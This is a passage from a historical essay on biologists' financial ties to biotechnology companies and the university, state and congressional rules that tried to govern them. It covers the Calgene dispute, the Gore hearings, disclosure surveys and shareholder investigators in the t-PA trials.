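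Each of these arrangements might have been acceptable on its own, but together they allowed Valentine to work on nitrogen fixation in a university laboratory at Allied's expense, then pass a useful result to Calgene before the university had decided what to do with it. Calgene's founders and Allied, its part-owner, would have benefited, while the university might have got nothing. Valentine was also an investigator on a large National Science Foundation grant in the same field, so public money might have paid for some of the results. And since he had helped to negotiate Allied's grant, critics could ask whether he had been bargaining for the university or for his company's future investor.

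Nobody appears to have shown that Valentine transferred anything improperly. Charles Hess, dean of the agricultural college, said that he trusted Valentine but that many of the faculty did not. He said the conflict was real because work done on university time could appear to be going to Calgene. Some of the hostility was personal, because colleagues thought Valentine boasted. Others feared that a professor with a company might steer graduate students towards research that helped it.

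Hess told Valentine to choose between Calgene and his role in the Allied grant. Valentine left the grant and resigned from the Agricultural Experiment Station, a state-funded research body, but he kept his professorship and a seat on Calgene's scientific advisory board. He had recused himself from one project without divesting. This kept him from doing Allied's research on campus and then carrying it to Calgene, but he could still take other university work to the company.

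Roger Salquist, who later ran Calgene, thought the row did the company little harm but discouraged other Davis professors from founding companies. He had an obvious interest in playing down the conflict, though Valentine also thought colleagues might have found it easier to start companies if Calgene's own start had been smoother.

### Five presidents at Pajaro Dunes

In March 1982 Donald Kennedy, the president of Stanford, invited the heads of Harvard, MIT, the California Institute of Technology and the University of California to Pajaro Dunes, on the coast near Monterey. Executives of 11 corporations, including DuPont, Eli Lilly and Genentech, and some faculty members also came. The organisers did not admit the public or the groups that had criticised the rush to commercialise biology.

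In the Pajaro Dunes statement, the participants tried to protect university research from secrecy. They accepted a brief delay in publication so that a university could apply for a patent, but not much more. They suggested that universities publish the relevant parts of their contracts with industry or let a faculty committee examine them. They said that if a professor with a major stake in a company had helped develop an invention, the university should ordinarily license the invention to other companies as well. They also advised universities not to invest in their professors' companies without strong safeguards, for much the same reasons Harvard's faculty had given in 1980.

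They were less definite about the professors' own shares. They acknowledged that biologists increasingly owned "significant blocks of stock" in companies, and that this could create conflicts of interest when combined with public funding and consulting. But they left the rules to each university and described their statement as an agenda rather than a policy. Kennedy said that nobody had voted on it and that anyone who attended could disown any part of it.

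Al Meyerhoff, who led a coalition of labour, environmental and consumer groups, called much of the document window dressing. He complained that the participants had not said what conflict-of-interest rules universities should have, or how much researchers should tell the public about their company ties. The chairman of Harvard's department of cellular and molecular biology thought the guidelines were vague because administrators and companies wanted to avoid firm ones. Another explanation is that the presidents lacked the authority to impose a common rule on five faculties. Samuel Eletr, a company president who attended, told Culliton, a reporter for *Science*, that such questions were internal university matters.

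### California's public filings

California Rural Legal Assistance, an activist law firm, sent the state's Fair Political Practices Commission a report accusing several Davis professors of conflicts of interest because they consulted for industry. The commission enforces California's ethics law for public officials, including researchers at state universities. Since 1978, however, its regulation 18705 had exempted these researchers' decisions about teaching and research.

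The commission filed an amendment on 4 June 1982, and it took effect thirty days later. UC Davis does not say that the law firm's report led to the amendment, but the firm had raised the same problem with the commission. *Conflict of Interest Policy for Principal Investigator* (Naples, 1986) reproduces the amended regulation and explains how California State University, the state's other large university system, applied it. A researcher in charge of a project had to disclose any financial interest in a private sponsor that paid for all or part of the work. This covered shares worth more than $1,000, income of $250 or more in the previous year, and any post as a director, officer or employee. The researcher filed a disclosure before the university accepted the money, again when the sponsor renewed it, and within 90 days of the end.

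A researcher with such an interest could still do the project if an independent campus committee reviewed it first. The California rule was unusual because anyone could ask to see the filing. Scholars later used these filings to study biologists' ties to companies.

California State University's trustees did not adopt the rule until January 1985, and the detailed policy followed a year later. But the rule lasted. Menchaca and Wallace (2005), two lawyers for the commission, wrote that the commission had restated the disclosure requirements in a new regulation that May.

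The rule had large gaps. The law did not cover private universities such as Stanford. A professor at a state university who owned $1 million of shares in a gene-splicing company, but funded the laboratory entirely with NIH grants, did not have to file anything. Even the Davis case would have fit the rule poorly, because Valentine's stake was in Calgene while the sponsor was Allied. Under the University of California's *Disclosure of Financial Interest in Private Sponsors of Research* (2010), a later version of its policy, a stake in a company that the sponsor partly owns does not count as a stake in the sponsor. In 1984 the commission adopted a separate regulation on related companies, which might have closed this gap.

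The filings also gave only a rough idea of how much a researcher stood to gain. In the 2010 version, researchers report the value of their shares in bands, and the top band starts at $1 million. Boyer's $37 million in Genentech would have fallen in the same band as a $1.1 million holding.

### Yale's test of "significant effect"

Yale's president, A. Bartlett Giamatti, set out a different approach in *Science* on 24 December 1982. He doubted that a professor could do full-time university work and also be deeply involved in a company. He proposed that Yale should presume a professor was deeply involved if he or she managed a company that applied his or her research, or owned enough of its shares to have "a significant effect" on its decisions.

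Yale would then review the relationship. The professor might have to take unpaid leave for about a year. To keep the company role or the shares after that, the professor would have to give up tenure and become an adjunct, or leave Yale. Professors could still do ordinary consulting for up to one day in seven, and a young company short of cash could pay its consultants in shares. Professors would describe their outside work in an annual report to the president. Giamatti considered this disclosure the best protection against conflicts, and did not want colleagues to monitor one another.

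Yale's test measured control, which is a reasonable guide to how much of a professor's attention a company will take but a poor guide to temptation. A professor with 1 per cent of a company worth $100 million has $1 million at stake but little say in how it is run, and would probably pass. A professor with 40 per cent of a new company worth $50,000 has $20,000 at stake and would probably fail.

| Rule | What brought a professor under it | What happened to the shares | Who could see the report |
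|---|---|---|---|
| Harvard, 1981 | Any outside commitment | The professor could keep them, but could not run the company | The dean or a faculty committee |
| California, 1982 | Private money for the professor's research | The professor could keep them if a committee reviewed the project | Anyone who asked |
| Yale, 1982 | Managing a company, or owning enough shares to influence it | The professor could keep them, but perhaps not a full-time post | The university administration |

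All three rules were meant to protect students, working time and the free exchange of results. Giamatti worried that graduate students would not know whether they were working for the university, the professor or the company. California State University's review committees had to consider whether research was open and the researchers were free to publish.

There is little evidence on how often students suffered. Joseph found Harvard students divided. One, in the laboratory of Frederick Ausubel, a biologist who consulted for a company, had heard "miserable tales" of neglect from others but liked the opportunities he got himself. The Office of Technology Assessment, which advised Congress, commissioned interviews at six universities and 15 companies for *University/Industry Relationships* (1984). Nearly 85 per cent of those who answered thought that industry ties had not changed how university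 research was done. Slightly more than half saw no effect on students' education, and the rest thought that any effect was good. But the sample was not representative, and many interviewees were benefiting from the arrangements.

### The gap over advice to government

A professor who owned shares in a biotechnology company and advised NIH on biohazards could follow all of these rules without telling NIH about the shares. Harvard and Yale wanted to know about outside work mainly because it might compete with teaching and research, and neither policy required the university to pass the information on. California's filings were public, but they covered only researchers with private sponsors.

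The participants at Pajaro Dunes nearly addressed the problem. Early in their statement, they listed harms that industry ties might cause, including damage to the university's role as "a credible and impartial resource". A page later, in discussing what research agreements should protect, they repeated almost the whole list but left that item out.

California's ethics law treated members of a state advisory board as public officials if agencies had regularly adopted the board's recommendations over a long period without significant changes. It exempted outside consultants who reached their conclusions independently and had no authority beyond giving advice. A biologist under contract to a state agency could therefore own shares in a company, tell the agency that the company's engineered microbe was safe, and have nothing to disclose under that law. The exemption makes sense if the danger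 is an official who misuses public power, but much less sense when an agency lacks the expertise to question the advice.

Representative Albert Gore, who chaired a House subcommittee investigating these ties, raised the problem at a conference in Philadelphia in late 1982. The Harvard Crimson's *Tackling 'Technology Transfer'* printed part of his speech. Gore said Congress needed "a reasonably neutral source of advice" on recombinant DNA, and that it would be disastrous if the best university scientists were all on the payrolls of companies with money at stake in the policy.

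Two years later, the Office of Technology Assessment noted that most universities relied on an honour system to enforce their consulting rules, and it set out the arguments over disclosure. Taxpayers had paid for much of the research, so they arguably had a right to know when a professor who testified about a hazardous chemical also consulted for its manufacturer. But listeners might dismiss sound testimony because of the tie, even though someone who knew both the laboratory and the factory might judge the hazard better. Keeping the tie secret would avoid that mistake, but it would also prevent listeners from asking whether the adviser's work for the company had improved the advice or slanted it.

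## The Gore hearings of 1981 and 1982

When Gore called for neutral advice in Philadelphia, he had already chaired two sets of hearings on universities and biotechnology companies. He was a Democrat from Tennessee who led the oversight subcommittee of the House Science and Technology Committee. His subcommittee held both sets of hearings jointly with the committee's research subcommittee. The first, "Commercialization of Academic Biomedical Research", took place on 8 and 9 June 1981. The second, "University/Industry Cooperation in Biotechnology", took place on 16 and 17 June 1982.

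A contract between Hoechst, a West German chemical and drug company, and Massachusetts General Hospital, a Harvard affiliate, dominated the discussion. Hoechst announced on 20 May 1981 that it would give the hospital $50 million over ten years for research in molecular genetics. Johnson reports that Gore asked whether industry was "skimming off the cream produced by decades of taxpayer funded work".

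### What Hoechst got for its money

When biotechnology emerged, large companies lacked the staff or expertise to enter the field, so they turned to universities, according to the National Academies' *University-Industry Relations*. Hoechst funded a new department of molecular biology at the hospital. Culliton put the total at $70 million, but the figure usually given is Johnson's $50 million.

The hospital would own the patents. Hoechst would have the first option to license anything that came out of a project it had funded, and the two sides would negotiate each licence according to how much Hoechst had contributed to that patent. The hospital's scientists could publish when they chose, as long as they told the hospital authorities in advance, and they could collaborate with anyone. Hoechst could also send its people to the hospital for training and advice.

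Hoechst could not tell the hospital what to study, but it could refuse to pay for a particular project. That gave it less control than the power to choose projects would have, but scientists who know which proposals a sponsor has turned down can guess what to propose next.

Ronald Lamont-Havers, the hospital's director of research, defended the agreement at the House hearing and before an NIH advisory committee the same week. The Harvard Crimson's *Biotechnology and the Faustian Dilemma* describes both appearances. At NIH, Donald Fredrickson asked whether industrial money would compromise the quality and independence of the hospital's research. Lamont-Havers replied that the agreement specifically protected academic integrity, and that people had voiced similar fears about federal money 30 years earlier. He said the government now paid for three-quarters of the country's biomedical research,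 and universities could never have achieved so much without that money. His comparison with federal funding is weaker than he suggested, because NIH does not sell drugs and has no use for an exclusive licence. Doris Merritt, an NIH official, feared that sponsors would press scientists to keep discoveries secret until they were ready to sell.

House members questioned Lamont-Havers hard. Gore then told reporters that the victims might be American taxpayers, who had supported the basic research from which foreign investors would profit. Lamont-Havers thought the members mainly wanted publicity, and promised that the hospital would publish everything as if no industrial money were involved. But the hospital had refused to give Congress the details of the agreement, and committee staff were discussing a subpoena.

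The sponsor's nationality seems to have mattered. That month Du Pont, an American company, promised $6 million to Harvard Medical School on similar licensing terms, and Harvard did not expect a formal investigation. But Hoechst's grant was about eight times larger, so nationality was not the only difference.

In a later summary published by The Harvard Crimson, Gore said distinguished scientists had told the subcommittee that such agreements could distort an institution's research priorities and strain the tradition of openness. Neither Johnson nor the newspaper mentions any member asking a scientist about shares. Both accounts are short, and the printed record of the first hearing has 166 pages, so a member may have asked.

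The Hoechst agreement was a poor starting point for that question, because the terms Johnson lists gave the hospital's scientists research money but no shares.

### Could the hospital keep the money separate?

Gore asked the General Accounting Office, which audits federal spending for Congress, to examine the contract. The office published a nine-page legal analysis on 16 October 1981.

The question mattered because of a patent law that Congress had passed in December 1980. The law let universities and other non-profit institutions own inventions they had made with federal money, subject to federal conditions. According to *University/Industry Relationships*, these conditions applied even if the government had paid only 1 or 2 per cent of an invention's direct costs. Hoechst therefore agreed to pay for all the equipment and other expenses of the research it sponsored.

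The Comptroller General, who heads the accounting office, told Gore that the hospital would have to account separately for every expense leading to an invention, including overheads, to show that Hoechst had paid. After reviewing the contract, he concluded that this was possible. The office expected difficulties if it was unclear whether Hoechst alone had supported the work behind a patent.

Such doubts were likely because the hospital's scientists could collaborate with colleagues who had NIH grants. This freedom was one of the agreement's best protections for open research, but it also made the accounts harder to keep separate. The office had analysed the contract before most of the work began, so it could say that separation was feasible but not whether the hospital would achieve it.

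Even perfect accounts would not have resolved Gore's objection, because an accountant can trace what the hospital spent on an invention after May 1981 but not the value of what its scientists had learned from earlier federal grants. But any company that reads a scientific journal also benefits from public research, and taxpayers fund science partly so that companies will use it. Gore's objection is stronger against an exclusive licence, which stops other companies from using a discovery that public money helped make possible.

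### The second hearing and the missing code of ethics

By the June 1982 hearing, recorded in the House Committee on Science and Technology's *University/industry cooperation in biotechnology* (1982), there were many more contracts to discuss. On 3 June, two weeks before the hearing, the chemical company Monsanto had announced a five-year, $23.5 million agreement with Washington University in St. Louis. Many earlier sponsors had picked one or two senior scientists to support. Under this agreement, any medical school researcher whose work fitted the programme could apply to a committee of four Monsanto scientists and four from the university, which would decide whose research to fund. David Kipnis, a professor who was to chair the committee, told Culliton that this arrangement would reduce the resentment that arises when one or two stars control a company's money.

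The subcommittee had meanwhile asked the National Academy of Sciences and the Association of American Universities, which represents leading research universities, to draft a code of ethics. In its 1981 request to the association, the subcommittee described "the metamorphosis of our scientific research force from educators to entrepreneurs" and warned of a loss of openness and of changes in research priorities, resource allocation and professors' relations with their students and universities.

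Lamont-Havers had conceded that guidelines would probably satisfy Gore, and said that his hospital had been working on its own guidelines since 1975. But a committee formed by the association decided that uniform guidelines were unnecessary. It argued that universities were already capable of "intelligent and thoughtful decisionmaking", and that policies fitted to each campus would work better than rules broad enough to cover them all. The five university presidents at Pajaro Dunes had also left the rules to each campus. The association offered to collect and share information instead of writing a code, and in September 1983 it set up the Clearinghouse on University-Industry Relations. The Academy later sponsored a roundtable to promote good working relationships among government, universities and industry.

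In the spring of 1984 the clearinghouse asked 56 universities for their policies on conflicts of interest and on delays in publication. Of the 51 that replied, 46 had a written conflict-of-interest policy, and most had revised it in the previous five years. Gore's hearings and the disputes at Harvard and Davis may each have encouraged some of these revisions, but the survey does not separate the causes. At 12 of the 22 public universities that replied, the policy was based on state law, so some state legislatures had already acted on the problem, although Congress had not.

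| What the clearinghouse found | Universities, out of 51 |
|---|---|
| A written conflict-of-interest policy | 46 |
| The university asks for reports, or the professor needs approval for outside work | 26 |
| The professor decides whether there is a possible conflict to report | 19 |
| A specific policy on shares or management roles in companies | 21 |
| A ban on such shares or roles | 0 |

The 19 universities that left the first step to the professor relied on professors to recognise their own conflicts of interest. Many of these policies required a report only if the professor intended to take shares or a management position in the company sponsoring the research. A professor who owned shares in the sponsor's competitor might not have had to report them.

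The 21 universities with policies on shares usually required the professor to tell the dean and get approval. Several state universities went further and limited how much of a company a professor could own if the company did business with the university. One of them, apparently in Wisconsin, set the threshold at 5 per cent. Above that, the company could win a commercial contract with the university only through competitive bidding, unless the professor was in no position to influence the decision. Another university normally refused to let professors take research money from a company in which they held significant stock. California's rule was less strict and allowed such projects to go ahead after a review. A few universities also required professors to tell students about any financial interest in the students' research.

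The survey is good evidence that most leading universities had rules by 1984, but much weaker evidence that the rules worked, because a university with a strict policy can still never learn about a professor's shares. Four years after Genentech went public, 30 of the 51 universities had no specific policy on shares.

### Why Congress left it to the universities

In these years Congress passed laws on universities and industry mostly to bring them closer together. The 1980 patent law gave universities inventions to license. In August 1981, two months after Gore's first hearing, a tax law gave companies a 25 per cent credit on 65 per cent of their payments to universities for basic research, so a company paying $1 million could save up to $162,500. In March 1982 Representative Henry Waxman introduced a bill that would have requested a study of how commercialisation was affecting biomedical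 research, but would have imposed no new restrictions.

Gore's committee also had little power over NIH. *Congressional Activities Regarding Misconduct and Integrity in Science* (Gold, 1993) describes separate hearings that Gore held in 1981 on scientific fraud. The committee decided to "wait and see", partly because it had no real authority to write laws for NIH. That authority belonged to the Energy and Commerce Committee. Gold does not discuss the hearings on commercialisation, but the same obstacle would have applied to any law that worked through NIH grants.

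Another reason may be that there was less evidence to support a law on scientists' shares than one on fraud. The fraud hearings followed four widely reported cases of alleged misconduct, and more cases came to light over the next few years. Even so, Congress had to override President Reagan's veto in 1985 to require institutions with NIH funding to have a procedure for investigating fraud. Reagan objected to political control over scientific research. A law on scientists' shares would probably have met the same objection, and Gore had a troubling contract but no proof that a shareholder's advice had harmed a patient or public agency. Congress took up researchers' shares again in the late 1980s, in hearings on clinical trials.

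Gore does not seem to have sought a law in 1981. An aide told The Harvard Crimson that Congress had never suggested it would intervene directly, beyond encouraging universities to keep track of their commitments. In his Philadelphia speech, Gore called some of the new ties healthy and said that the best alternative was more public funding and that the government should not be afraid to act "when warranted".

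Congress had a reasonable case for waiting to legislate. The Hoechst and Monsanto agreements worked so differently that a law written for one might have suited the other badly. Industry also still funded little academic research. Edward David, president of Exxon's research company, estimated that companies spent about $200 million a year on it, roughly 4 per cent of what the federal government spent. Even Merritt, the NIH official who had warned about secrecy, thought universities had a remarkable record of regulating themselves.

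But the universities had an interest in the outcome. Merritt had been a dean of research before joining NIH, and the association's members wanted contracts like the ones Gore was questioning. A university that banned shares on its own might lose its best biologists to one that allowed them. A common rule would have removed that risk among the universities that adopted it, and this is the strongest reason to think the association was wrong to refuse one. The same risk may explain why no university in the survey had a ban, although the universities may simply have believed that disclosure was enough.

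Merritt also said that the public and the government lacked the knowledge to judge for themselves, and so might have to trust university leaders. People who rely on experts in this way have a reason to find out whether those experts own shares.

### How much the hearings dealt with safety advice

The hearings seem to have dealt mainly with who would profit from public research, and very little with whether shareholders could give sound advice on safety. Johnson discusses both problems and illustrates the second with the Solicitor General's remark about Walter Gilbert, but she calls only the first a major topic of the June 1981 hearing. When the subcommittee requested a code of ethics, it named harms to research and university life and did not mention advice to government.

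The Clearinghouse on University-Industry Relations recognised two kinds of conflict of interest. A professor might neglect university duties because of outside work, or might use influence within the university for personal gain. Neither covered advice to government, which the Harvard and Yale rules had also left out.

In November 1982 Gore held three days of hearings on the scientific, religious and ethical implications of human genetic engineering. In Philadelphia the following month, he put the need for neutral advice first among his concerns about industry ties. According to The Harvard Crimson, he also described a less obvious danger, that a university's contracts might prevent even scientists with no stake of their own from discussing their work. The Hoechst agreement partly guarded against this by letting scientists publish, though they might still hesitate to criticise the company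 that paid for their department.

More public funding, Gore's preferred remedy, would have made universities less dependent on such contracts, but it would not have changed the advice of a professor who already owned shares.

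## How many biologists had company ties

Gore's subcommittee mostly heard about individual contracts, which could not show whether founders such as Gilbert and Valentine were typical of their field. Researchers began to count company ties in the mid-1980s, some by surveying companies and professors and others by looking for professors' names in public records. Both methods showed that ties were common, but neither gave a good estimate of how many biologists owned shares.

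### What companies and professors reported

David Blumenthal, a health policy researcher, led several of the surveys. In 1984 his team questioned 106 biotechnology companies. *Industrial support of university research in biotechnology* (Blumenthal, Gluck and colleagues, 1986) reported that nearly half of such companies paid for research in universities. The team thought industry might be supporting as much as a quarter of all biotechnology research in higher education. Companies paid for only a small part of academic research as a whole, so biotechnology probably depended on their money far more than most subjects did.

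The Pink Sheet reported that, in the same survey, 41 per cent of companies with university research ties had gained at least one trade secret from the university work they supported. The figure shows that secrecy was widespread among these companies, but not how much research they kept secret.

A second paper, *University-industry research relationships in biotechnology* (Blumenthal, Gluck and colleagues, 1986), reports a survey of more than 1,200 faculty members at 40 universities. Biotechnology researchers with industrial support published, patented and earned more than colleagues without it. They were also much more likely to say that their research had led to trade secrets and that commercial considerations had influenced their choice of projects. The survey could not show that company money caused these differences, because companies may have chosen researchers who were already productive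 and interested in commercial work.

Powledge's *Student-Faculty Ties Examined* reports that most of the almost 700 graduate students and postdoctoral researchers surveyed in 1985 thought the benefits of industry money outweighed its risks. But *Managing the Triple Helix in the Life Sciences*, in Issues in Science and Technology, reports that 34 per cent of those whose advisers had industry support felt constrained in discussing their results with other scientists. A little over a third of the sample had such support, directly or through the people they worked with, so this was roughly one in eight of all the trainees. That is still less reassuring than what the Office of Technology Assessment found in its interviews.

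These surveys classified professors by whether a company funded their research, which is a poor guide to whether they owned shares. A professor who held a founder's stake in a company but funded their laboratory only with NIH money would have been counted as having no industrial support.

### Looking for authors' names in company records

In a study published in 1996, Sheldon Krimsky, a professor of urban and environmental policy at Tufts University, and three colleagues used public records to look for scientists' financial interests, instead of relying on what the scientists chose to report. They collected the original articles that 14 leading journals of biology and medicine had published in 1992, and kept the 789 with a first or last author at a Massachusetts university or other academic institution. They then checked the names of those 1,105 authors against records of the officers and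 scientific advisers of Massachusetts biotechnology companies, and of inventors on international patents and patent applications.

Krimsky's team counted an author as having a financial interest if he or she met any one of three conditions:

- being an officer or director of a company with a commercial interest in the research, or owning at least 10 per cent of its stock
- sitting on a biotechnology company's scientific advisory board
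- being an inventor on a patent or application closely related to the article.

By this definition, 267 of the 789 articles (34 per cent) had at least one lead author with an interest. Almost none of the articles mentioned these interests, although only two of the 14 journals required authors to disclose them in 1992, according to Scientific American's *The Ties That Bind*.

The 34 per cent figure depends heavily on how a company tie is defined. *Scientific journals and their authors' financial interests* (1998), a later paper on the same data, gives a separate percentage for each condition. The numbers of articles and authors in the table are approximate, except for 267.

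| What counts as a tie | Share | Number |
|---|---|---|
| Officer, director or owner of at least 10 per cent of the stock | 7% of articles | 55 of 789 |
| Seat on a scientific advisory board | 20% of articles | 158 of 789 |
| Inventor on a related patent or application | 22% of articles | 174 of 789 |
| Any of the three | 34% of articles | 267 of 789 |
| Any of the three, counting authors instead of articles | 15% of authors | 166 of 1,105 |

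Someone could use the same records on the same scientists to report that 7, 15 or 34 per cent had a tie. The first three rows add up to 49 per cent because some articles met more than one condition. The share of authors is less than half the share of articles, partly because some authors with ties published several papers, and each paper counted separately.

The patent condition is the least useful for a study of shareholders, because an inventor may get part of a university's royalties without owning any of the company that pays them. Without that condition, between 20 and 27 per cent of the articles still had a tie, depending on how many had lead authors who met both of the other conditions. Even these ties may not have involved shares, because a company could pay its advisory board in fees, shares or both. David Baltimore, who chaired the advisory board of Collaborative Research and was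 also a director, would have met two of the conditions whether his stake was worth $5,000 or $5 million.

The study also missed many interests. Its list of companies covered only Massachusetts, so it would not have counted a Harvard biologist's work advising a company in California. Krimsky's team left out consulting and smaller personal shareholdings because it had no data on them. A scientist who owned 9 per cent of a $100 million company, a $9 million stake, could therefore have been counted as having no financial interest.

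Michael Macknin of the Cleveland Clinic Foundation co-wrote a 1996 study that found zinc lozenges shortened colds. According to Scientific American, Macknin had reportedly bought stock in the company that made the lozenges before the article came out. The stock soared after publication, and he made $145,000 by selling some of his shares. The journal's editors knew about the investment, but its readers did not, and a search of company boards and patents would not have found it.

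In other ways the count may have been too high. A seat on a biotechnology company's advisory board counted even if the company's business had little to do with the article. Krimsky's team also chose Massachusetts for its many biomedical researchers, and the state's many biotechnology companies probably made ties more common there than in most states. Kreeger's *Fourteen Journals Surveyed on Financial Interest of Authors* shows that more than a quarter of the sample came from the *Journal of Biological Chemistry*, and that fewer than 6 per cent of that journal's articles had Massachusetts authors. The 34 per cent figure is therefore good evidence about a major centre of the industry but not about American biology as a whole.

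Counting authors' disclosures would not have solved the problem. Krimsky and Rothenberg (2001) later examined journals with disclosure policies and found that nearly two-thirds had published no disclosures of personal financial interests. Authors may have had few interests to report, or may have ignored the policies.

### The national surveys of 1995 and 2007

In 1995 Blumenthal's group surveyed a much broader sample than before: 2,052 life sciences faculty members at the 50 American universities that did the most research. Issues in Science and Technology reports that 28 per cent had some research support from industry, with 36 per cent in clinical departments and 21 per cent elsewhere. Nearly 60 per cent of the scientists had consulted for industry in the previous three years, and about a quarter of those consultants called it a major source of extra income.

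The survey also asked about start-up companies, which is probably the closest it came to counting founders with shares. Of the faculty with industry funding, 14.3 per cent reported a start-up, compared with 6 per cent of the others. Since about 28 per cent of respondents had industry funding, about 8 per cent of all respondents had a start-up, and roughly half of these had no industry funding for their research. A rule that covered only research sponsors, as California's did, would have missed that half.

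In a parallel survey of company executives in 1994, 88 per cent of life science companies reported using professors as consultants, but only 7 per cent reported that faculty members were significant owners. The sample included some of the country's largest chemical and drug companies, in which few professors could have owned a significant share, so the percentage would probably have been higher among young biotechnology companies. The 7 per cent figure also does not measure what share of professors were owners. Relias Media's *Many academics on industry boards* later reported that academics held nearly 10 per cent of the board seats at publicly traded healthcare companies, but that figure does not measure what share of academics had such ties.

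In the 1990s, researchers with company money were still more likely than others to keep their work secret. Blumenthal reported in 1996 that 14.5 per cent of faculty with industrial support said their work had resulted in trade secrets, compared with 4.7 per cent of those without it. Thirty-five per cent of the supported faculty had taken commercial considerations into account when choosing a topic, compared with 14 per cent of the others. The differences are large, but most of the supported researchers reported neither.

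Direct industry funding had declined by the next survey, in late 2006 and early 2007. *Industry support of academic life science research may be dropping* (Medical Xpress, 2009) reports results from almost 2,100 faculty members at the 50 universities with the most NIH funding. Twenty per cent had received industry funding in 2006, down from 28 per cent in 1995. But almost 53 per cent had had some relationship with industry in the previous three years, including consulting, paid speaking and advisory boards. Eric Campbell, the study's senior author, suggested that stricter university rules and public disapproval might explain the decline. Darren Zinner, who led the study, also pointed to changes in the drug and biotechnology industries and to the doubling of NIH's budget, which may have made company money less necessary.

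Rates of patenting and trade secrecy had more than doubled since 1985 among researchers without corporate sponsorship. Commercial habits may have spread throughout universities. About half of the faculty with start-ups in the 1995 survey had no industry funding, so some of these researchers may also have had shares or start-ups.

### Ties among advisers, and the advice they gave

Most of these counts cover professors in general, few of whom were advising a government on biohazards at any one time. Krimsky was partly interested in advice, though, and complained in *Without Promoting Conflicts Of Interest?* that the debate over industry ties had almost ignored society's need for independent academics, who sit on public advisory committees and risk assessment panels.

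In *Conflicts of interest among committee members*, Krimsky and Schwab (2017) examined the National Academies committee that had written a report on genetically engineered crops. Food Tank reports that six of the committee's 20 members had a financial conflict of interest by the study's criteria. Some had research funding from companies in the field, and others had relevant patents or patent applications. That share is close to the one-third of articles in the 1996 study, but this may be a coincidence, since the definitions differed and a single committee is a tiny sample.

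Campbell rejected the excuse that industry ties were too common for agencies to find experts without them. Fewer than 65 per cent of full professors in the 2007 survey had a relationship with industry, so he said that NIH and the Food and Drug Administration "just need to look a little harder". His argument is persuasive for an established field with thousands of senior scientists, but less so for a new technique that only a few laboratories have mastered.

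None of the counts measured whether a tie had changed anyone's judgment. *Nature* made this objection to Krimsky's 1996 study in an editorial the following February. It thought that virtually every good paper relevant to biotechnology from the east and west coasts of the United States probably had an author with a financial interest, and asked "but what of it?" It argued that the papers' measurements and conclusions were in principle unaffected, and noted that Krimsky's team had not claimed to find any fraud. Krimsky called the journal naive for thinking that science operates outside a social context. *Nature* was right about the study's limits, but its defence works better for laboratory results than for safety advice, because another laboratory can repeat a measurement but not a committee's judgment about how much risk is acceptable.

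A Canadian team compared scientists' financial ties with their opinions on safety, though for a class of drugs rather than recombinant DNA. Krimsky describes the study in *Science on Trial* (2003). The researchers collected medical journal articles published between March 1995 and September 1996 on calcium channel antagonists, which treat high blood pressure. They classified each article as supportive of the drugs, neutral or critical, then asked the authors about their finances. Ninety-six per cent of the supportive authors had a financial relationship with a manufacturer of the drugs, compared with 60 per cent of the neutral authors and 37 per cent of the critical ones.

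The gap is large, but it does not show whether the payments came before the doctors' support for the drugs. Manufacturers may have paid doctors who already liked the drugs, and more than a third of the critics had taken company money without becoming supporters.

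## Researchers with stock in the drugs they tested, 1988 to 1990

By the late 1980s biotechnology companies had drugs to test on patients, and Congress returned to the subject of scientists' shares, this time those held by researchers in clinical trials. A trial tests one company's product and can move its share price on the day the result appears, whereas a safety rule affects a whole industry, usually slowly. The people at risk from a trial are also easier to identify, since they are the patients in it and, later, the patients of any doctor who believes the result.

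Krimsky recounts that in 1984 the *New England Journal of Medicine* became the first leading medical journal to make authors of research articles disclose their ties to companies. Newspapers began to report on university scientists who owned equity in the treatments they were evaluating.

Representative Ted Weiss, a New York Democrat, chaired a House subcommittee that oversaw federal health agencies. When Mervis, in *Ted Weiss Urges Science To Clean Up Its Act*, asked about his concerns over publicly funded science, Weiss summed them up as "accountability". His subcommittee held a hearing on 29 September 1988, which the House Committee on Government Operations' *Federal response to misconduct in science* (1989) records, and another on 13 June 1989 under the title *Is science for sale?*

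### Genentech shareholders in the t-PA trials

Genentech used recombinant DNA to make tissue plasminogen activator (t-PA), a protein that dissolves the blood clots that cause many heart attacks. Analysts had long expected it to become the first genetically engineered drug with $1 billion in annual sales, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Rejection of Genentech's Heart Drug Surprises Biotechnology Investors* (1987). An advisory panel of the Food and Drug Administration turned it down in May 1987, but the agency approved it that November. The Scientist's *Takeover Is Rx For tPA Blues At Genentech* puts t-PA's 1989 sales at $196 million, about 61 per cent of Genentech's total, so the value of the company's shares depended mainly on the drug.

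NIH was sponsoring trials of t-PA. According to the Pink Sheet, Weiss's subcommittee alleged that two members of the NIH executive committee overseeing the trials had Genentech stock and stock options. In 1994 George Galasso, an NIH official, told BioWorld about a *New England Journal of Medicine* paper that had raved about a new drug. As he remembered it, a footnote disclosed that NIH had supported the research and that 60 per cent of its authors had stock in the company. Galasso refused to name the drug, but BioWorld learned elsewhere that it was t-PA.

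The two figures describe different groups, so both could be right, but one is an allegation and the other was recalled five years later. Neither account gives the value of anyone's shares. The authors declared their stock to readers, but it isn't clear whether the two committee members had told NIH about theirs.

Victor Marder, a haematologist at the University of Rochester, had served on the board that monitored the first of these trials. He testified that the investigators ran them so that "even if someone were biased the data could not be changed". He suspected that t-PA and streptokinase, a cheaper clot-dissolving drug, won approval within a week of each other because someone had hurried one and delayed the other, but he thought both drugs deserved approval.

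His defence covers the measurements but not the choices investigators make before and after them, such as which treatments to compare and how enthusiastically to write up the result. Other researchers could at least check the conclusions by running another trial. In 1990 a very large Italian study found t-PA no more effective than streptokinase, which cost a tenth as much. A major study in 1993 found t-PA superior, but the Los Angeles Times' *Genentech Stock Falls After Journal Questions Drug's Value* reports that a leading medical journal considered it only slightly better.

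The Italian study shows roughly how much a trial result could cost a shareholder. Genentech's shares stood at $27.25 before the news and fell by about $2.50, or 9 per cent, over the next few days. An investigator with 1,000 shares would have lost about $2,500 on paper. Analysts thought the shares would have fallen further without a takeover deal with the drug company Roche.

Nobody showed that the t-PA investigators' shares had changed their results. Galasso complained that the shares made the research less useful even if it was sound. He thought the investigators had been right to declare them, but he expected that a doctor in Iowa who read the footnote would wait for someone else to test the drug. Taxpayers would then have paid for a trial that doctors did not trust.

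### Scheffer Tseng and Spectra Pharmaceutical

Scheffer Tseng's case involved a much smaller company and, as far as anyone reported, much larger stakes. Tseng was a research fellow at the Massachusetts Eye and Ear Infirmary, a Harvard affiliate, where he tested a vitamin A ointment for dry eyes. He and his supervisor, Kenneth Kenyon, helped organise Spectra Pharmaceutical Services, which was to make and sell the ointment.

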